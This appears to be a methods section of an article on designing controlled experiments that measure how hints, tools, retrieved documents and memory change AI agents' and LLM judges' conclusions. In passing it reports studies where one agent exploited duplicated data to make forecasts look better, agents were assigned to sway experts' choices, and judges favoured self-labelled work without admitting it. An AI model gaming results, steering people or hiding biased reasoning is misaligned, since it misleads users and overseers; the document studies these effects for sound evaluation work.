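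In results for Claude Opus 4.7 on five sets of tasks, false cues overturned 287 of 747 correct verdicts (38%), and correct cues fixed 150 of 232 wrong ones (65%). On the largest set, 500 software tasks, the judge's accuracy fell from 79% to 63%. The judge seems to have followed cues more readily when they were right, but task difficulty may explain this. It received correct cues only on tasks it had first got wrong, which were probably harder, and its verdicts on hard tasks may be easier to change in either direction. Testing every task with both a correct and a false cue would remove this difference in difficulty.

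### Random direction when there is no fair blind arm

Assistance may be hard to remove because it is built into a product, or the people who work without it may differ from those who use it. In either case, the experimenter can give everyone assistance and randomize which conclusion it favors.

Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin of Anthropic tested random hints on human analysts in *How AI Agents Shape Experts' Judgment Calls*, published in October 2026. The results therefore don't measure how AI agents respond to hints, but the design works for both. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, 61 people with experience in causal inference took part, and 50 of them worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They had to advise a fictional farming cooperative on whether to expand an advisory programme. This involved four choices of method, such as how to measure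 productivity, each between two reasonable options. For each choice, the experimenters secretly and randomly assigned the agent an option to argue for. The agent was not allowed to distort the data and had to concede if the evidence went against its option.

The other 11 analysts chose to work without an agent, and six of them made serious errors, compared with three of the 50 who used one. This is not a fair comparison, because the 11 were less experienced on average.

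The random assignment provides a baseline without them. Let a be the share of analysts who choose option A when the agent argues for A, and b the share who choose A when it argues for B. If each direction is equally likely, the expected share of choices that match the agent's preference is

m = ½a + ½(1 − b), so a − b = 2m − 1

If the agent has no influence, a equals b and m is 50%, however popular option A is. The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, so its preference swung their choices by 2 × 0.86 − 1 = 72 percentage points. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* gives match rates of 81% to 92% for the four choices, which correspond to swings of 62 to 84 points.

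The final recommendation changed much less. When the agent favored expanding the programme, 54% of analysts recommended it, compared with 36% when the agent favored another course. This 18-point difference can be compared directly with the 72 points, but not with the 86%. Before making the recommendation, the analysts had calculated results that they could compare with a fixed threshold for productivity growth. The agent could still have affected those results through the earlier choices of method.

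The evidence for an effect on the recommendation is also weak. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* reports p = 0.037 for the overall recommendation without adjustment and p = 0.069 in the main model, which adjusted for differences between participants. Both tests are one-sided, meaning they can detect an effect in only one direction. An operator who measured only the steps of an investigation could therefore greatly overestimate how much a hint changes its conclusion.

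Analysts who had stated a preference before the agent argued its case switched in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed and 6% when it agreed. The experimenters had deliberately strengthened the agents' preferences, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary use.

Random direction measures the whole distance between two opposite pushes. If c is the share who would choose A without any assistance, then

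a − b = (a − c) + (c − b)

and the two parts remain unknown unless someone measures c. An AI agent can usually supply it, as in *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026). Three commercial agents analysed samples of financial data and concluded whether they contained a signal for timing the market. Each agent received the same samples with no added sentence, with a sentence claiming that earlier research had found a genuine signal, and with a sentence claiming that timing was very unlikely to work. On 160 samples, they concluded that there was a signal at these rates:

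| Agent | Sceptical sentence | No added sentence | Optimistic sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | 32% | 46% | 61% |
| Sol | 19% | 38% | 59% |
| Terra | 34% | 68% | 87% |

Opus moved 14 points down and 15 up, while Terra moved 34 down and only 19 up. Reporting only Terra's total swing of 53 points would have hidden this imbalance. The optimistic sentence also produced more positive conclusions on samples that contained no signal.

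The study's middle condition, labelled neutral, is a blind arm because it has no sentence of similar length in place of the hint. Part of Terra's lopsided response could therefore come from adding a sentence at all, whatever it said. If the two claims had equally strong effects in opposite directions, adding any sentence would have to lower the rate by 7.5 points to produce these figures. Starting from 68%, Terra's rate also had less room to rise than to fall.

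Some of Terra's runs exploited duplicated values in the samples, which made its forecasts look better than they were. This happened in 17 optimistic runs, 19 with no added sentence and 5 sceptical ones. Dropping these runs would have biased the comparison, because the added sentence seems to have affected how often they occurred. The experimenters instead kept them all and counted each one in the way least favorable to their own finding, as a negative conclusion in the optimistic arm and a positive one in the sceptical arm.

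## When the assistance is a tool or retrieved material

An alert is a single message, so a neutral message of the same length can take its place. Tools and search engines are harder to replace because they give the agent new things to do and more to read. In the server example, the assistance could be a search engine for reports on the company's past incidents. An agent with this search engine may make more tool calls, work with a longer context (the text the model is given), or run out of steps before it checks the backup schedule. Any of these could change its conclusion, even if the reports contained nothing useful.

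### Matching calls, steps and context length

An operator who adds the search engine must decide whether its calls come on top of the agent's usual limit or count towards it. Invented results for four arms show how much this matters:

| Calls allowed | Correct conclusions |
|---|---|
| 20 log searches | 60% |
| 25 log searches | 66% |
| 20 log searches and 5 report searches | 70% |
| 15 log searches and 5 report searches | 61% |

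Adding five report searches to an agent's 20 calls raises accuracy by 10 points, but five more log searches would have raised it by 6. The reports therefore add 4 points when both arms have 25 calls, and they add only 1 point when both have 20. An operator needs the 25-call comparison if the agent can be given more calls, and the 20-call comparison otherwise.

The same number of calls can return different amounts of text, since one call can return a single line or ten pages. Extra text can make the analysis worse, for example by making an important log line harder to find. To measure the effect of extra text, the operator can add an arm in which the search engine returns unrelated documents of similar length.

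A check that takes less work is to show the model the same passage twice. *CUE-R* (Jain and Vedam, 2026) gave a small model, Qwen-3 8B, five passages for each of 200 questions. Adding a second copy of one passage left its accuracy unchanged at 58.5%. One extra passage is a small addition, though, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of much longer contexts.

A tool's name or description can also suggest a conclusion, even if the agent never calls the tool. The operator can measure this effect with a placebo tool that has the same description but returns a "service unavailable" message for every call.

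### Being offered a tool, using it and benefiting from it

Comparing an arm with a tool to an arm without it measures the effect of offering the tool. The agent may never call the tool, may ignore its result, or may follow the result to a wrong conclusion. The transcripts show how often the agent called the tool, but not how much the calls helped.

Comparing the runs that used the tool with the runs that did not brings back the selection problem that affects comparisons of cases with and without alerts, because the agent decides when to call the tool and may do so mostly when a case is hard. In an invented experiment, the agent is right in 60% of blind runs and 66% of runs with the tool available. When the tool is available, the agent calls it in 40% of runs, and it is right in 48% of those runs and 78% of the others. The tool therefore appears to lower accuracy by 30 percentage points, even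 though offering it raised accuracy by 6.

If the offer changes nothing in runs that don't call the tool, the whole gain must come from the 40% that do:

effect among runs that used the tool = effect of the offer / share that used it = 6 / 0.40 = 15 points

Without the tool, those runs would have been right only 33% of the time.

The assumption fails if the description alone affects the agent. The operator can check this on cases where the agent never called the tool across many runs. If accuracy still differs between the arms on those cases, the offer has an effect of its own and the division isn't valid. The division also magnifies random error when few runs use the tool. If only 5% do, a 1-point error in the effect of the offer becomes a 20-point error.

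Requiring a tool call in every run avoids the division but measures a different effect, because it includes cases where the agent would not have used the tool.

### CHIVE and tools that read a model's activations

An agent can also use a tool heavily without benefiting from it. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested tools that read a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Researchers use these tools to explain why a model behaved as it did. To find out whether the explanations help, the team built CHIVE, an automated system that finds surprising behavior and tests its causes:

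1. The model under study answers each of several thousand prompts 30 times.
2. A second model looks for unexpected behavior and writes a yes-or-no question for counting how often it occurs.
3. An agent edits the prompt, collects 30 new responses and counts again. It usually does this 10 to 15 times with different edits.
4. A judge checks whether these experiments support the agent's explanation.

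Google's Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30.

CHIVE had already run each edit, so these results served as the answer key for testing the tools. A predictor agent read a fixed transcript and a description of one edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would change the behavior's rate by at least 30 percentage points. To reduce mislabeling from random variation, the experimenters counted an edit as effective only if it had moved the rate by at least 50 points and as ineffective only if it had moved it by 15 or less.

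In the blind arm, the predictor had only the transcript and the description. In each of three assisted arms, it could also make up to five calls to one tool:

- An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about activations.
- A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation in words.
- A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation down into labelled features.

The predictor could not change the prompt or the activations, because that would have let it run the experiment, or something close to it, instead of predicting the result.

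The table gives results for 1,294 claims about Gemma. The score is AUROC, the probability that the predictor rates a randomly chosen effective edit above a randomly chosen ineffective one, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Predictor | Transcript only | Activation oracle | Natural-language autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
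| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor, and the two autoencoders made Gemini clearly worse. The assisted arms had more calls and more text, which would usually favor them. With Opus, the experimenters also varied the number of calls from 2 to 10 and the amount of text each autoencoder call returned. The differences from the blind arm ranged from −0.012 to +0.004, and every 95% interval included zero. The tools did not help with a second model, Qwen3-8B, and they also did not help after another model optimised the prompts and settings for each tool overnight.

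The tools changed the yes-or-no answer of Opus, the predictor, on 8–16% of claims, mostly towards "no effect". With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that had an effect and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that did not. An operator who counted only changed answers would have correctly concluded that the tool influenced Opus, but might also have assumed that it was useful.

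In one case, the autoencoder's descriptions misled the predictor. Gemma had to call a tool for the streaming site Twitch and filled in the channel name "xqc", which nobody had requested. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor concluded that Gemma had picked a celebrity and that changing the default would make no difference. Without the autoencoder, the predictor had noticed that "xqc" appeared only in that default.

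A judge found that the autoencoder's output explicitly stated that the edited feature caused the behavior for only 3 of 479 effective edits. Weaker clues appeared for 47% of effective edits and 30% of ineffective ones, but the transcript seems to have contained nearly all the same information, since adding the clues to the transcript-only predictions raised the score by only 0.001.

This null result, an interval that includes zero, doesn't rule out a small benefit. The highest achievable score is also unknown, because some effects may be impossible to predict without running the edit. The test suits a reader of transcripts, because the cause is always something in the prompt. Similar tools did help in earlier studies where researchers had trained a model to hide something, and there the activations often reveal content that appears nowhere in the prompt. Better tools, or tools that intervene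 in a model instead of only reading it, might help more.

Anyone who can run the model can try the edit, so people mostly need these tools for questions that can't be checked that way, such as whether a model suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. In a post about the study, Karvonen and colleagues write that Anthropic often uses such tools in its system cards, the reports it publishes on new models. Most case studies in system cards include no comparison with a reader who sees only the transcript. They may describe a real finding, but without that comparison it is hard to tell how much of it came from the tool.

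Karvonen and colleagues also used CHIVE's experiments to train models to predict how edits would change their own behavior, then tested them on hints, which the training had not targeted. Before training, Qwen3-8B nearly always predicted that removing a hint would change its answer. After training, when the hint was the user's opinion, it predicted a change in 82% of cases where the hint had mattered and 9% where it had not. On multiple-choice questions, the figures were 83% and 53%. So even a model trained to predict the effects of edits gave too many false alarms to replace a blind arm.

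### Failing to find a memory and failing to use it

A blind arm for stored memory seems easy to create by asking the same question without the memory. *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (Yuan, Su and Yao, 2026) did this with 1,540 questions about long conversations between two people. GPT-5-mini answered each question once with five retrieved memories and once with none. A judge decided whether the memories had improved the answer, worsened it, left it unchanged, or changed it without affecting its correctness.

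When the answer with memory was wrong, the judge also looked for the cause. The search may have returned too little information, which is a failure to retrieve. Or it may have returned a relevant memory and the model still answered wrongly, which is a failure to use it. The study combined three ways of storing memories with three ways of searching them. These were the most and least accurate of the nine combinations:

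| Share of all questions | Raw excerpts, combined search | Extracted facts, keyword search |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 81.1% | 49.4% |
| Failed to retrieve | 11.4% | 46.3% |
| Failed to use | 6.2% | 3.9% |
| Contradicted the retrieved memories | 1.2% | 0.5% |

Retrieval was the larger problem in every combination, causing failures on 11–46% of questions, compared with 4–8% for failures to use a relevant memory the model had received. Failures to use are low in the right-hand column because the model received a relevant memory less often and so had fewer chances to fail, not because it used its memories better. When only correct answers and failures to use are counted, failures to use make up about 7% of the total in both columns.

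The experiment used one model and one set of conversations, with language models as judges. The two arms also had different instructions. The prompt with memories told the model to try its best even if they were insufficient, while the blind prompt told it to say it lacked information if it could not answer without the conversation. This could make the memories look more helpful than they were, although the model could hardly have guessed most personal details anyway. Using the same prompt with an empty list of memories in the blind arm would avoid the problem.

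An operator can separate the two kinds of failure without a judge by adding an arm in which they add the right memory to whatever the search returned. If accuracy is 20% without memory, 60% with ordinary retrieval and 85% with the right memory added, better retrieval could gain 25 points. The remaining 15 points are errors that the model makes even when it has the right memory.

An assistant can also apply a memory where it isn't relevant. *ConMem* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a restaurant for a vegetarian colleague. The assistant records that the user is vegetarian, and weeks later it refuses to suggest a steakhouse for the user's birthday. The paper's method decides whether to keep a memory by comparing responses with and without it on three invented requests: one where the memory should help, one where it should make no difference, and one where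 applying it would be a mistake.

One judge picks the better response without seeing the memory or knowing which response used it. A separate auditor decides whether the memory changed the response, and a difference counts only if it did. This avoids crediting the memory with chance differences, but the auditor may miss an influence that leaves no visible trace. The method agreed with users' own decisions about what to store in 75.2% of 1,079 cases, whereas storing everything would have agreed in 72.2%. Its advantage is clearer when decisions to store and not to store count equally, at 64.2% against 50%. The request where memory should make no difference is an easy test to borrow, even without the rest of the method.

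### Why removing one document at a time can mislead

An operator can find out which retrieved document mattered by removing each in turn and checking whether the conclusion changes. Jain and Vedam removed one passage per question, normally one with supporting facts that the model had reported using, and accuracy fell from 58.5% to 28.5%. When they instead replaced the passage with one that did not support the answer, accuracy fell to 27.0%. In a separate run with no passages, the model was right 22% of the time.

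Removing documents one at a time works badly when two of them contain the same crucial fact. In the server case, a change log and an email might both show that the unfamiliar address belongs to a contractor. Whichever one the operator removes, the other still supplies the fact, so the operator would find no effect either time and might conclude that neither document mattered.

Jain and Vedam tested this on 51 questions for which the search had found at least two supporting passages. They scored answers by F1, which here measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale of 0 to 100.

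| Passages removed | Average fall in F1 |
|---|---|
| First supporting passage | 20.5 |
| Second supporting passage | 18.6 |
| Both | 49.3 |

In 7 of the 51 questions, removing either passage alone did no harm, but removing both did. One of these questions was to identify a book series, and either of two articles was enough to answer it. With both removed, the model named the wrong series.

Such pairs explain only part of the gap in the table. For each question, Jain and Vedam also compared removing both passages with the more harmful of the two single removals, and the drop from removing both was only 4.6 points larger on average. So in many questions one passage mattered far more than the other, but which one varied. Someone who saw only the averages of 20.5 and 18.6 might conclude that both passages always matter a little.

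The opposite error occurs when the agent needs both documents, for instance if one links the address to a company and the other shows that the company had a contract. Removing either document then eliminates the whole benefit, so adding the two effects counts the same loss twice.

For an important pair of documents, the operator can run four arms: both documents, only the first, only the second, and neither. Doing this for every pair in a long list is impractical, since 20 documents form 190 pairs. A reasonable shortcut is to group documents that state the same fact and remove each group as a whole.

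### Chosen and random documents

A random-document control tests whether the search chose well by replacing the chosen document with one drawn at random from the same collection. Removing documents cannot show this, because almost any additional document might have helped. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026) used this control on synthetic medical cases with parts of the patient's record hidden. The model, Qwen 3.8 27B, could give a diagnosis, ask for more information or defer to a doctor. When it asked, it chose one hidden item, saw the patient's answer, and then had to diagnose or defer. In the control arm, it saw a random item from the same hidden part of the record instead.

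There were 105 such pairs, and in 24 of them the random draw happened to pick the same item as the model. The other 81 gave these results:

| | Chosen item | Random item | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model gave a diagnosis | 51 (63.0%) | 40 (49.4%) | +13.6 points (1.2 to 25.9) |
| Diagnosis was correct | 35 (43.2%) | 29 (35.8%) | +7.4 points (−3.7 to 18.5) |

The chosen items led to 11 more diagnoses, of which 6 were correct and 5 wrong. They seem to have made the model more likely to give a diagnosis without making its diagnoses more reliable. Yang and Wu ranked a correct diagnosis above deferring, and deferring above a wrong diagnosis. By this ranking, the chosen item gave a better result in 16 pairs, a worse one in 16 and an equal one in 49.

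Even the 13.6-point increase in diagnoses is uncertain. Its interval excludes zero, but a second test gave p = 0.052. The figure also covers only pairs in which the chosen item and the randomly drawn item differ. Over all 105 pairs the increase was 10.5 points, which Yang and Wu treat as inconclusive. This lower figure estimates how much choosing improves on a random draw, because a random draw will sometimes pick the same item.

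The study drew one random item per pair, and several draws would have given a steadier baseline. It also covered only 50 patients. Both arms of the comparison added an item, so it can't show how much either kind of item helped. A separate baseline ran the same model on the same evidence with nothing added, but it also limited the model to diagnosing or abstaining. Comparing it with either arm would mix the effect of the added item with the effect of that limit.

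A document on the same topic that lacks the crucial fact is a stricter control than a random document from a large collection, which will usually be irrelevant. The choice of control does not always affect the result. When Jain and Vedam replaced the supporting passage, accuracy was 35.4% whether the substitute was random, similar to the question or similar to the original passage.

### Better evidence or a copy of the answer

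A retrieved document can help the agent reason about a case, as a report on how to recognise stolen credentials would, or it can contain the answer, as would a report on the incident itself that ends "cause: stolen credentials". The second kind of document works much like a hint.

*Answer Presence Drives RAG Rewriting Gains* (Li, Hua and colleagues, 2026) examined retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers with the help of retrieved documents. In the systems studied, one model rewrites the retrieved passages and a smaller model reads the result. Rewriting can raise F1 by tens of points. About 80% of the rewritten texts contained the exact answer, though developers usually attribute the gains to better organisation of the evidence.

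A common test is to hide the answer in the rewritten text and see whether any of the gain over the original passages remains. Li and colleagues hid it in five ways, with these results for a Qwen2.5-7B reader on two sets of questions:

| What replaced the answer | F1 compared with the original passages, HotpotQA | F1 compared with the original passages, 2WikiMultihopQA |
|---|---|---|
| The word "mask" in square brackets | −4.0 | +4.1 |
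| The word "removed" in square brackets | −8.9 | −4.3 |
| "the answer was removed" | −6.7 | −6.4 |
| "thing" | −9.1 | −7.8 |
| Three hash signs | −6.6 | −3.3 |

An experimenter who used only the first replacement, the usual one, would conclude that rewriting helps on the second set even without the answer. Each of the other four leads to the opposite conclusion. A test that depends on hiding words should therefore use several replacements and report the range of results.

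Li and colleagues' main experiment depends less on the choice of replacement because both arms used the same one, the bracketed "mask". One arm masked the answer and a placebo arm masked a random stretch of the same length, so any effect that the mask has in both arms cancels out. In one of the 12 comparisons, masking the answer lowered F1 by 39.6 points and masking random words lowered it by 6.3, a difference of 33.3. Across all 12, the difference ranged from 28 to 64 points.

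These drops show that the reader depended heavily on seeing the answer, but not that rewriting merely copies it. In the questions behind these figures, the original passages also contained the answer. The rewriter had made it easier to find, which is arguably part of organising evidence well. Masking the answer also damages the most important sentence, whereas a random mask usually damages a less important one.

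Adding the answer to rewritten texts that lacked it had a much smaller effect. Putting a note with the answer at the start of the text raised F1 in 10 of 12 comparisons, by 0.7 to 9.7 points, while inserting the bare answer in the middle lowered it in 9 of 12. The questions were different and probably harder, so these gains are not directly comparable with the losses from masking. Still, the results suggest that the reader also needs text that connects the answer to the question.

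For the server agent, an operator could test four versions of an incident report: the full report, the report without its stated cause, the report with an equally long passage removed from elsewhere, and the stated cause alone. If the cause alone helps nearly as much as the full report, the agent is mostly copying it. When removing the cause, the operator should also remove paraphrases such as "someone had obtained the password", which the exact matching used by Li and colleagues would miss.

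## Judging whether the conclusion changed and whether it improved

Comparing arms requires a rule for deciding when two conclusions differ. This is easy for the server agent, which chooses from four options, but many agents write a report of several paragraphs, and two reports rarely match word for word.

### From reports to comparable conclusions

The simplest solution is to have the agent end its report with a verdict from a fixed list, which must be the same in every arm. A list loses some detail, because two runs may both answer "stolen credentials" while one recommends locking the account and the other recommends waiting. Structured fields keep more of it. For the server, the fields could be the cause, the agent's confidence in it, and the recommended action, and the operator can compare each field across runs.

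Confidence needs to be a separate outcome because it can change when the verdict doesn't. Suppose an alert leaves the verdict at "stolen credentials" but raises the agent's stated confidence from 60% to 90%. If the company automatically locks accounts when confidence exceeds 80%, the alert triggers a lock. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) measures both outcomes when a model receives advice. Models that could see their own first answer became more confident in it than the advice alone would explain. An agent that answers before and after an alert may therefore report a different confidence from one that has the alert from the start.

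"Undetermined" should count as a conclusion, because treating it as a wrong answer can make harmful assistance look useful. Suppose an agent works through 100 cases with these invented results:

| | Correct | Wrong | Undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind arm | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| Assisted arm | 55 | 40 | 5 |

If "undetermined" scores zero, the alerts raise the agent's score from 50 to 55. If it scores half a point, they lower it from 65 to 57.5. *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (2026) uses both scoring rules for ties because they measure different things. The operator should report the number of correct, wrong and undetermined answers, since readers may disagree about how much worse a wrong answer is than "undetermined".

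The program that extracts the verdict from the report also has to be fixed in advance. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) applied two extraction rules to the same stored answers from one model on a set of maths problems, and the measured accuracy was 23.2% with one rule and 56.6% with the other. If an extraction rule often fails on reports that mention an alert, it would produce a difference between the arms even if the agent's conclusions were the same.

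Some reports, such as those giving advice, don't fit into fields. The operator then needs a judge, either a person or a language model, to compare them. The judge also needs a definition of a material change, meaning a change that would alter what someone does.

### A test of material change

Tannenbaum (2026), in *Beyond the Final Prompt*, used such a definition to measure how the earlier part of a conversation affects a model's answer to the last message. The study covered 180 conversations, half from a commercial collection and half from a public dataset called PRISM. For each one, GPT-5.4 mini answered the same final message in three conditions:

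- with the full conversation before it
- with nothing before it
- with a summary of the earlier conversation, at most 160 words long, by a model that had not seen the final message

The second condition is a blind arm, and the other two add different amounts of context. GPT-5.5 then read the full conversation and compared the three answers, labeled A, B and C in random order. It counted a difference as material only if it could change what the user does. To qualify, the answers had to differ in their recommendation or factual conclusion, the kind of deliverable, whether they respected an explicit constraint, or whether they refused or asked for clarification. Differences in wording, tone, organization or detail did not count.

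| Compared with the full conversation | Final message alone | Final message and summary |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that differed materially | 44.7% (33.8 to 56.1) | 30.8% (20.2 to 42.1) |
| Average satisfaction score, from 0 to 4 | 3.31 | 3.78 |

Answers based on the full conversation had an average satisfaction score of 3.80, so the summary almost eliminated the difference in quality. Yet nearly a third of the answers still differed materially. The judge scored the full-conversation answer higher than the summary-based one in 11.4% of cases and lower in 8.5%, and the other 80% or so were tied. At least 10.9% of cases must therefore have had materially different answers with equal scores. For instance, two answers may recommend different laptops and both be good. The scale may also have been too coarse to separate good answers, since both averages were close to the maximum.

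These percentages are weighted by how many suitable conversations each source contained. Without earlier context, 68.5% of answers changed materially in the commercial collection and 35.4% in PRISM, so the overall figure depends heavily on the mix of sources. Counting shared words would have been a poor substitute for the judge, because it put even the summary-based answers far from the full-conversation answers, at an average distance of 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1.

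The study's main gap is that the model answered only once in each condition. Two answers to the same full conversation would also sometimes differ materially, so the 44.7% includes run-to-run variation, which Tannenbaum did not measure. No human checked the judge's decisions.

### Changed conclusions and better conclusions

A change in conclusion can be an improvement or a mistake. Suppose an operator knows the correct answer in 100 invented cases and runs each case once in both arms:

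| | Correct with assistance | Wrong with assistance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when blind | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Wrong when blind | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The agent is right in 60 cases in each arm, so its accuracy does not change. But with assistance, 15 conclusions went from wrong to right and 15 from right to wrong, so at least 30 changed. Some of the 25 conclusions in the bottom right may also have changed, from one wrong answer to another. If 10 of them did, 40 conclusions changed in total.

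The net benefit depends only on the two cells off the diagonal:

net change in accuracy = (corrected − spoiled) / all cases = (15 − 15) / 100 = 0

The 45 cases that were right in both arms and the 25 that were wrong in both don't affect the difference in accuracy between the arms. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, therefore uses only the 15 cases that were right only in the blind arm and the 15 that were right only in the assisted arm.

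A net change of zero is also weak evidence that the assistance is harmless on average. With 30 such cases out of 100, the 95% interval for the net change runs from about −11 to +11 points. Singh recommends choosing a margin in advance and testing whether the difference is smaller than that. If the true difference is zero, the number of cases needed for an 80% chance of passing the test is

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × d / m²

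where d is the share of cases that are right in only one arm and m is the margin. For d = 0.30 and a margin of 5 points, the operator would need 742 cases.

Accuracy often stays similar even when many answers change. Singh examined 1,707 published comparisons between a language model and a compressed version of it. The two versions had identical accuracy in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. The same calculation can be used to compare an agent's answers with and without assistance.

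Text added to the prompt can have a similar effect even when it is meaningless. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put long strings of made-up words before test questions and asked each question many times. With per-question effects δᵢ, they calculated the average size of the effect, ignoring its direction:

(|δ₁| + |δ₂| + … + |δ_N|) / N

For GPT-4.1 on one set of questions, average accuracy changed by 0.0 points, but accuracy on individual questions rose or fell by an average of 4.3 points. On the worst-affected tenth of questions, accuracy fell by an average of 19.7 points. The last two figures already have an estimate of random variation subtracted. The affected questions differed almost completely from model to model, so an operator who switches models can't assume the same cases will be vulnerable.

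The rates within each row of the table also help estimate how the assistance would affect accuracy on other cases. *Are You Sure?* (2023), an early experiment in which models reconsidered their answers after a challenge, calculates separately how often right and wrong answers change. In the invented table, the assistance makes 15 of 60 right conclusions wrong (25%) and corrects 15 of 40 wrong ones (37.5%). If these rates stayed the same on easier cases, where the blind agent is right 80% of the time, the assistance would make 20 right conclusions wrong per 100 cases and correct only 7.5, lowering accuracy by 12.5 points.

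A change from one wrong answer to another does not affect accuracy, but it can still matter. If the credentials were stolen, "misconfigured job" and "software fault" are both wrong, but they would lead to different people fixing different things. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) scores answers to maths problems both as right or wrong and by the number given. Stronger models looked steadier when scored as right or wrong, but the numbers they gave still varied.

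Accuracy also gives every case equal weight. If the 15 corrected conclusions had been false alarms and the 15 spoiled ones became missed intrusions, the company would be worse off with the assistance.

### Hiding the arm from the judge

A judge who believes that alerts help may be more generous to a report they know came from the assisted arm.

Even a filename can affect a judge's score. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) asked three recent models to score the writing in four of his own texts from 0 to 10. Each text appeared under six filenames, such as "Document_from_Claude" and "Document_from_Sergey", and each model scored every combination 152 times. The average effects of the names were mostly 0.2 points or less, but on one text the choice of name changed Claude Sonnet 5.5's average score by up to 0.85 points. The direction of the effect also varied between texts, so averaging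 over many cases might hide the bias without removing it from individual comparisons.

Labels can bias a judge even when there is no writing style to recognise. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models judge sets of story requirements that models had picked from a shared list. Judges gave higher scores to sets labelled as their own and lower scores to sets labelled as another model's, regardless of which model had picked them. Without labels, they no longer favoured their own. Asking a judge for its reasons will seldom reveal this kind of bias. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), labels giving an answer's source or date shifted judges' verdicts, but the judges rarely mentioned the labels in their written reasons.

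Even after filenames and arm labels are removed, an assisted report may reveal its arm through a phrase like "this confirms the alert" or by quoting the alert's identifier. The operator can give the judge only the structured fields, or have another model delete references to the assistance and check a sample of the edited reports for lost content. A second model can then check for remaining leaks, as it did for the blind arm's inputs, by guessing which report in each pair came from the assisted arm, but good guesses here may also reflect real differences in the conclusions.

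The judge still needs the evidence to decide whether a report is correct. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), judges flagged 73–80% of the text of error-free answers as wrong when they had only the answer, compared with 25–57% when they also had the source material behind it. A more capable judge did not make up for the missing source. For the server case, the judge should get the same frozen logs for both reports, with the alert removed. If it got only the logs that each run had found, differences in the searches could reveal which arm each report came from.

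Because judges may favor whichever report comes first, the operator can have the judge compare each pair twice, reversing the order the second time, and treat contradictory decisions as unresolved. Tannenbaum repeated 48 cases with the labels in a different order. The judge made the same decision about material change in 91.7% of them when comparing the full conversation with the final message alone, and in 85.4% when comparing the full conversation with the summary. Reversing the order can't reveal a bias towards assisted reports, because the judge would favor them in either position.

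### Unstable judges and counts of changes

Judges also vary when they rescore the same work. In a test described in *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), the same judge scored fixed agent transcripts three times, and the overall success rates had standard deviations of less than one percentage point. Individual verdicts can be much less stable. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) had three judges reassess 100 software patches, and the judges repeated their earlier verdicts in only 86–91% of cases.

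This instability matters most when the operator counts changes. If a judge marks each report right or wrong and reverses its mark 10% of the time when it grades the same report again, about 10% of cases will seem to change even if both arms produced identical reports. These reversals may largely cancel out in net accuracy, but each one adds to the number of changes. The operator can avoid part of this problem by automatically giving identical conclusions the same mark, and may avoid more by comparing the two reports directly.

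### Judge errors that differ between arms

A judge that makes the same kinds of error in both arms usually makes the effect look smaller. Let p be the true share of correct conclusions, t the share of correct conclusions that the judge accepts, and f the share of wrong ones that it accepts. The judge will report an accuracy of

q = t × p + f × (1 − p)

If t is 90% and f is 20% in both arms, a true gain of 10 points appears as (0.90 − 0.20) × 10 = 7 points.

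If the judge's error rates differ between the arms, the results can show an effect that doesn't exist. Suppose the true accuracy is 60% in both arms, but wrong conclusions sound more convincing when the agent can cite an alert, so the judge accepts 40% of them in the assisted arm. Measured accuracy will then be 62% in the blind arm and 70% in the assisted arm.

Li found errors of this kind when fixed judges compared versions of software agents. Three judges assessed patches from 35 agents for 250 software problems, and Li checked their verdicts against test results. On the same problems, the judges accepted failed patches from the more successful half of the agents 21–26 percentage points more often than failed patches from the other half. Assistance that makes an agent's reports more polished could have a similar effect, though the study did not test this.

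The tests are an imperfect standard. Another model disputed the test result for 41 of 175 failed patches that most of the judges had accepted, and people had not yet reviewed the patches. But the disputed results were no more common among stronger agents, so they do not seem to explain the pattern.

In a separate comparison of two customer-service agents on retail tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet achieved the required result 9 points more often than GPT-4o, but one judge, GPT-6 Sol, rated GPT-4o 17.8 points better. The judge probably penalised Claude for breaking a rule against calling a tool and replying to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule in every conversation, GPT-4o broke it much less often, and the official score did not count violations. An operator could make the same mistake by adding a tool that changes the agent's habits and then using a judge that penalises the new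 habits. The judge's instructions should therefore define a correct conclusion in the same way as the answer key.

The operator might try to correct the judge's figures with error rates measured in the blind arm:

p = (q − f) / (t − f)

For the invented assisted arm, the formula gives (0.70 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20), or about 71%. The false gain grows from 8 points to 11 because the formula divides it by the denominator, 0.70. When Li used error rates from old versions to correct new ones, the average error in the software comparisons rose from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Error rates therefore have to come from the same arm as the reports being corrected.

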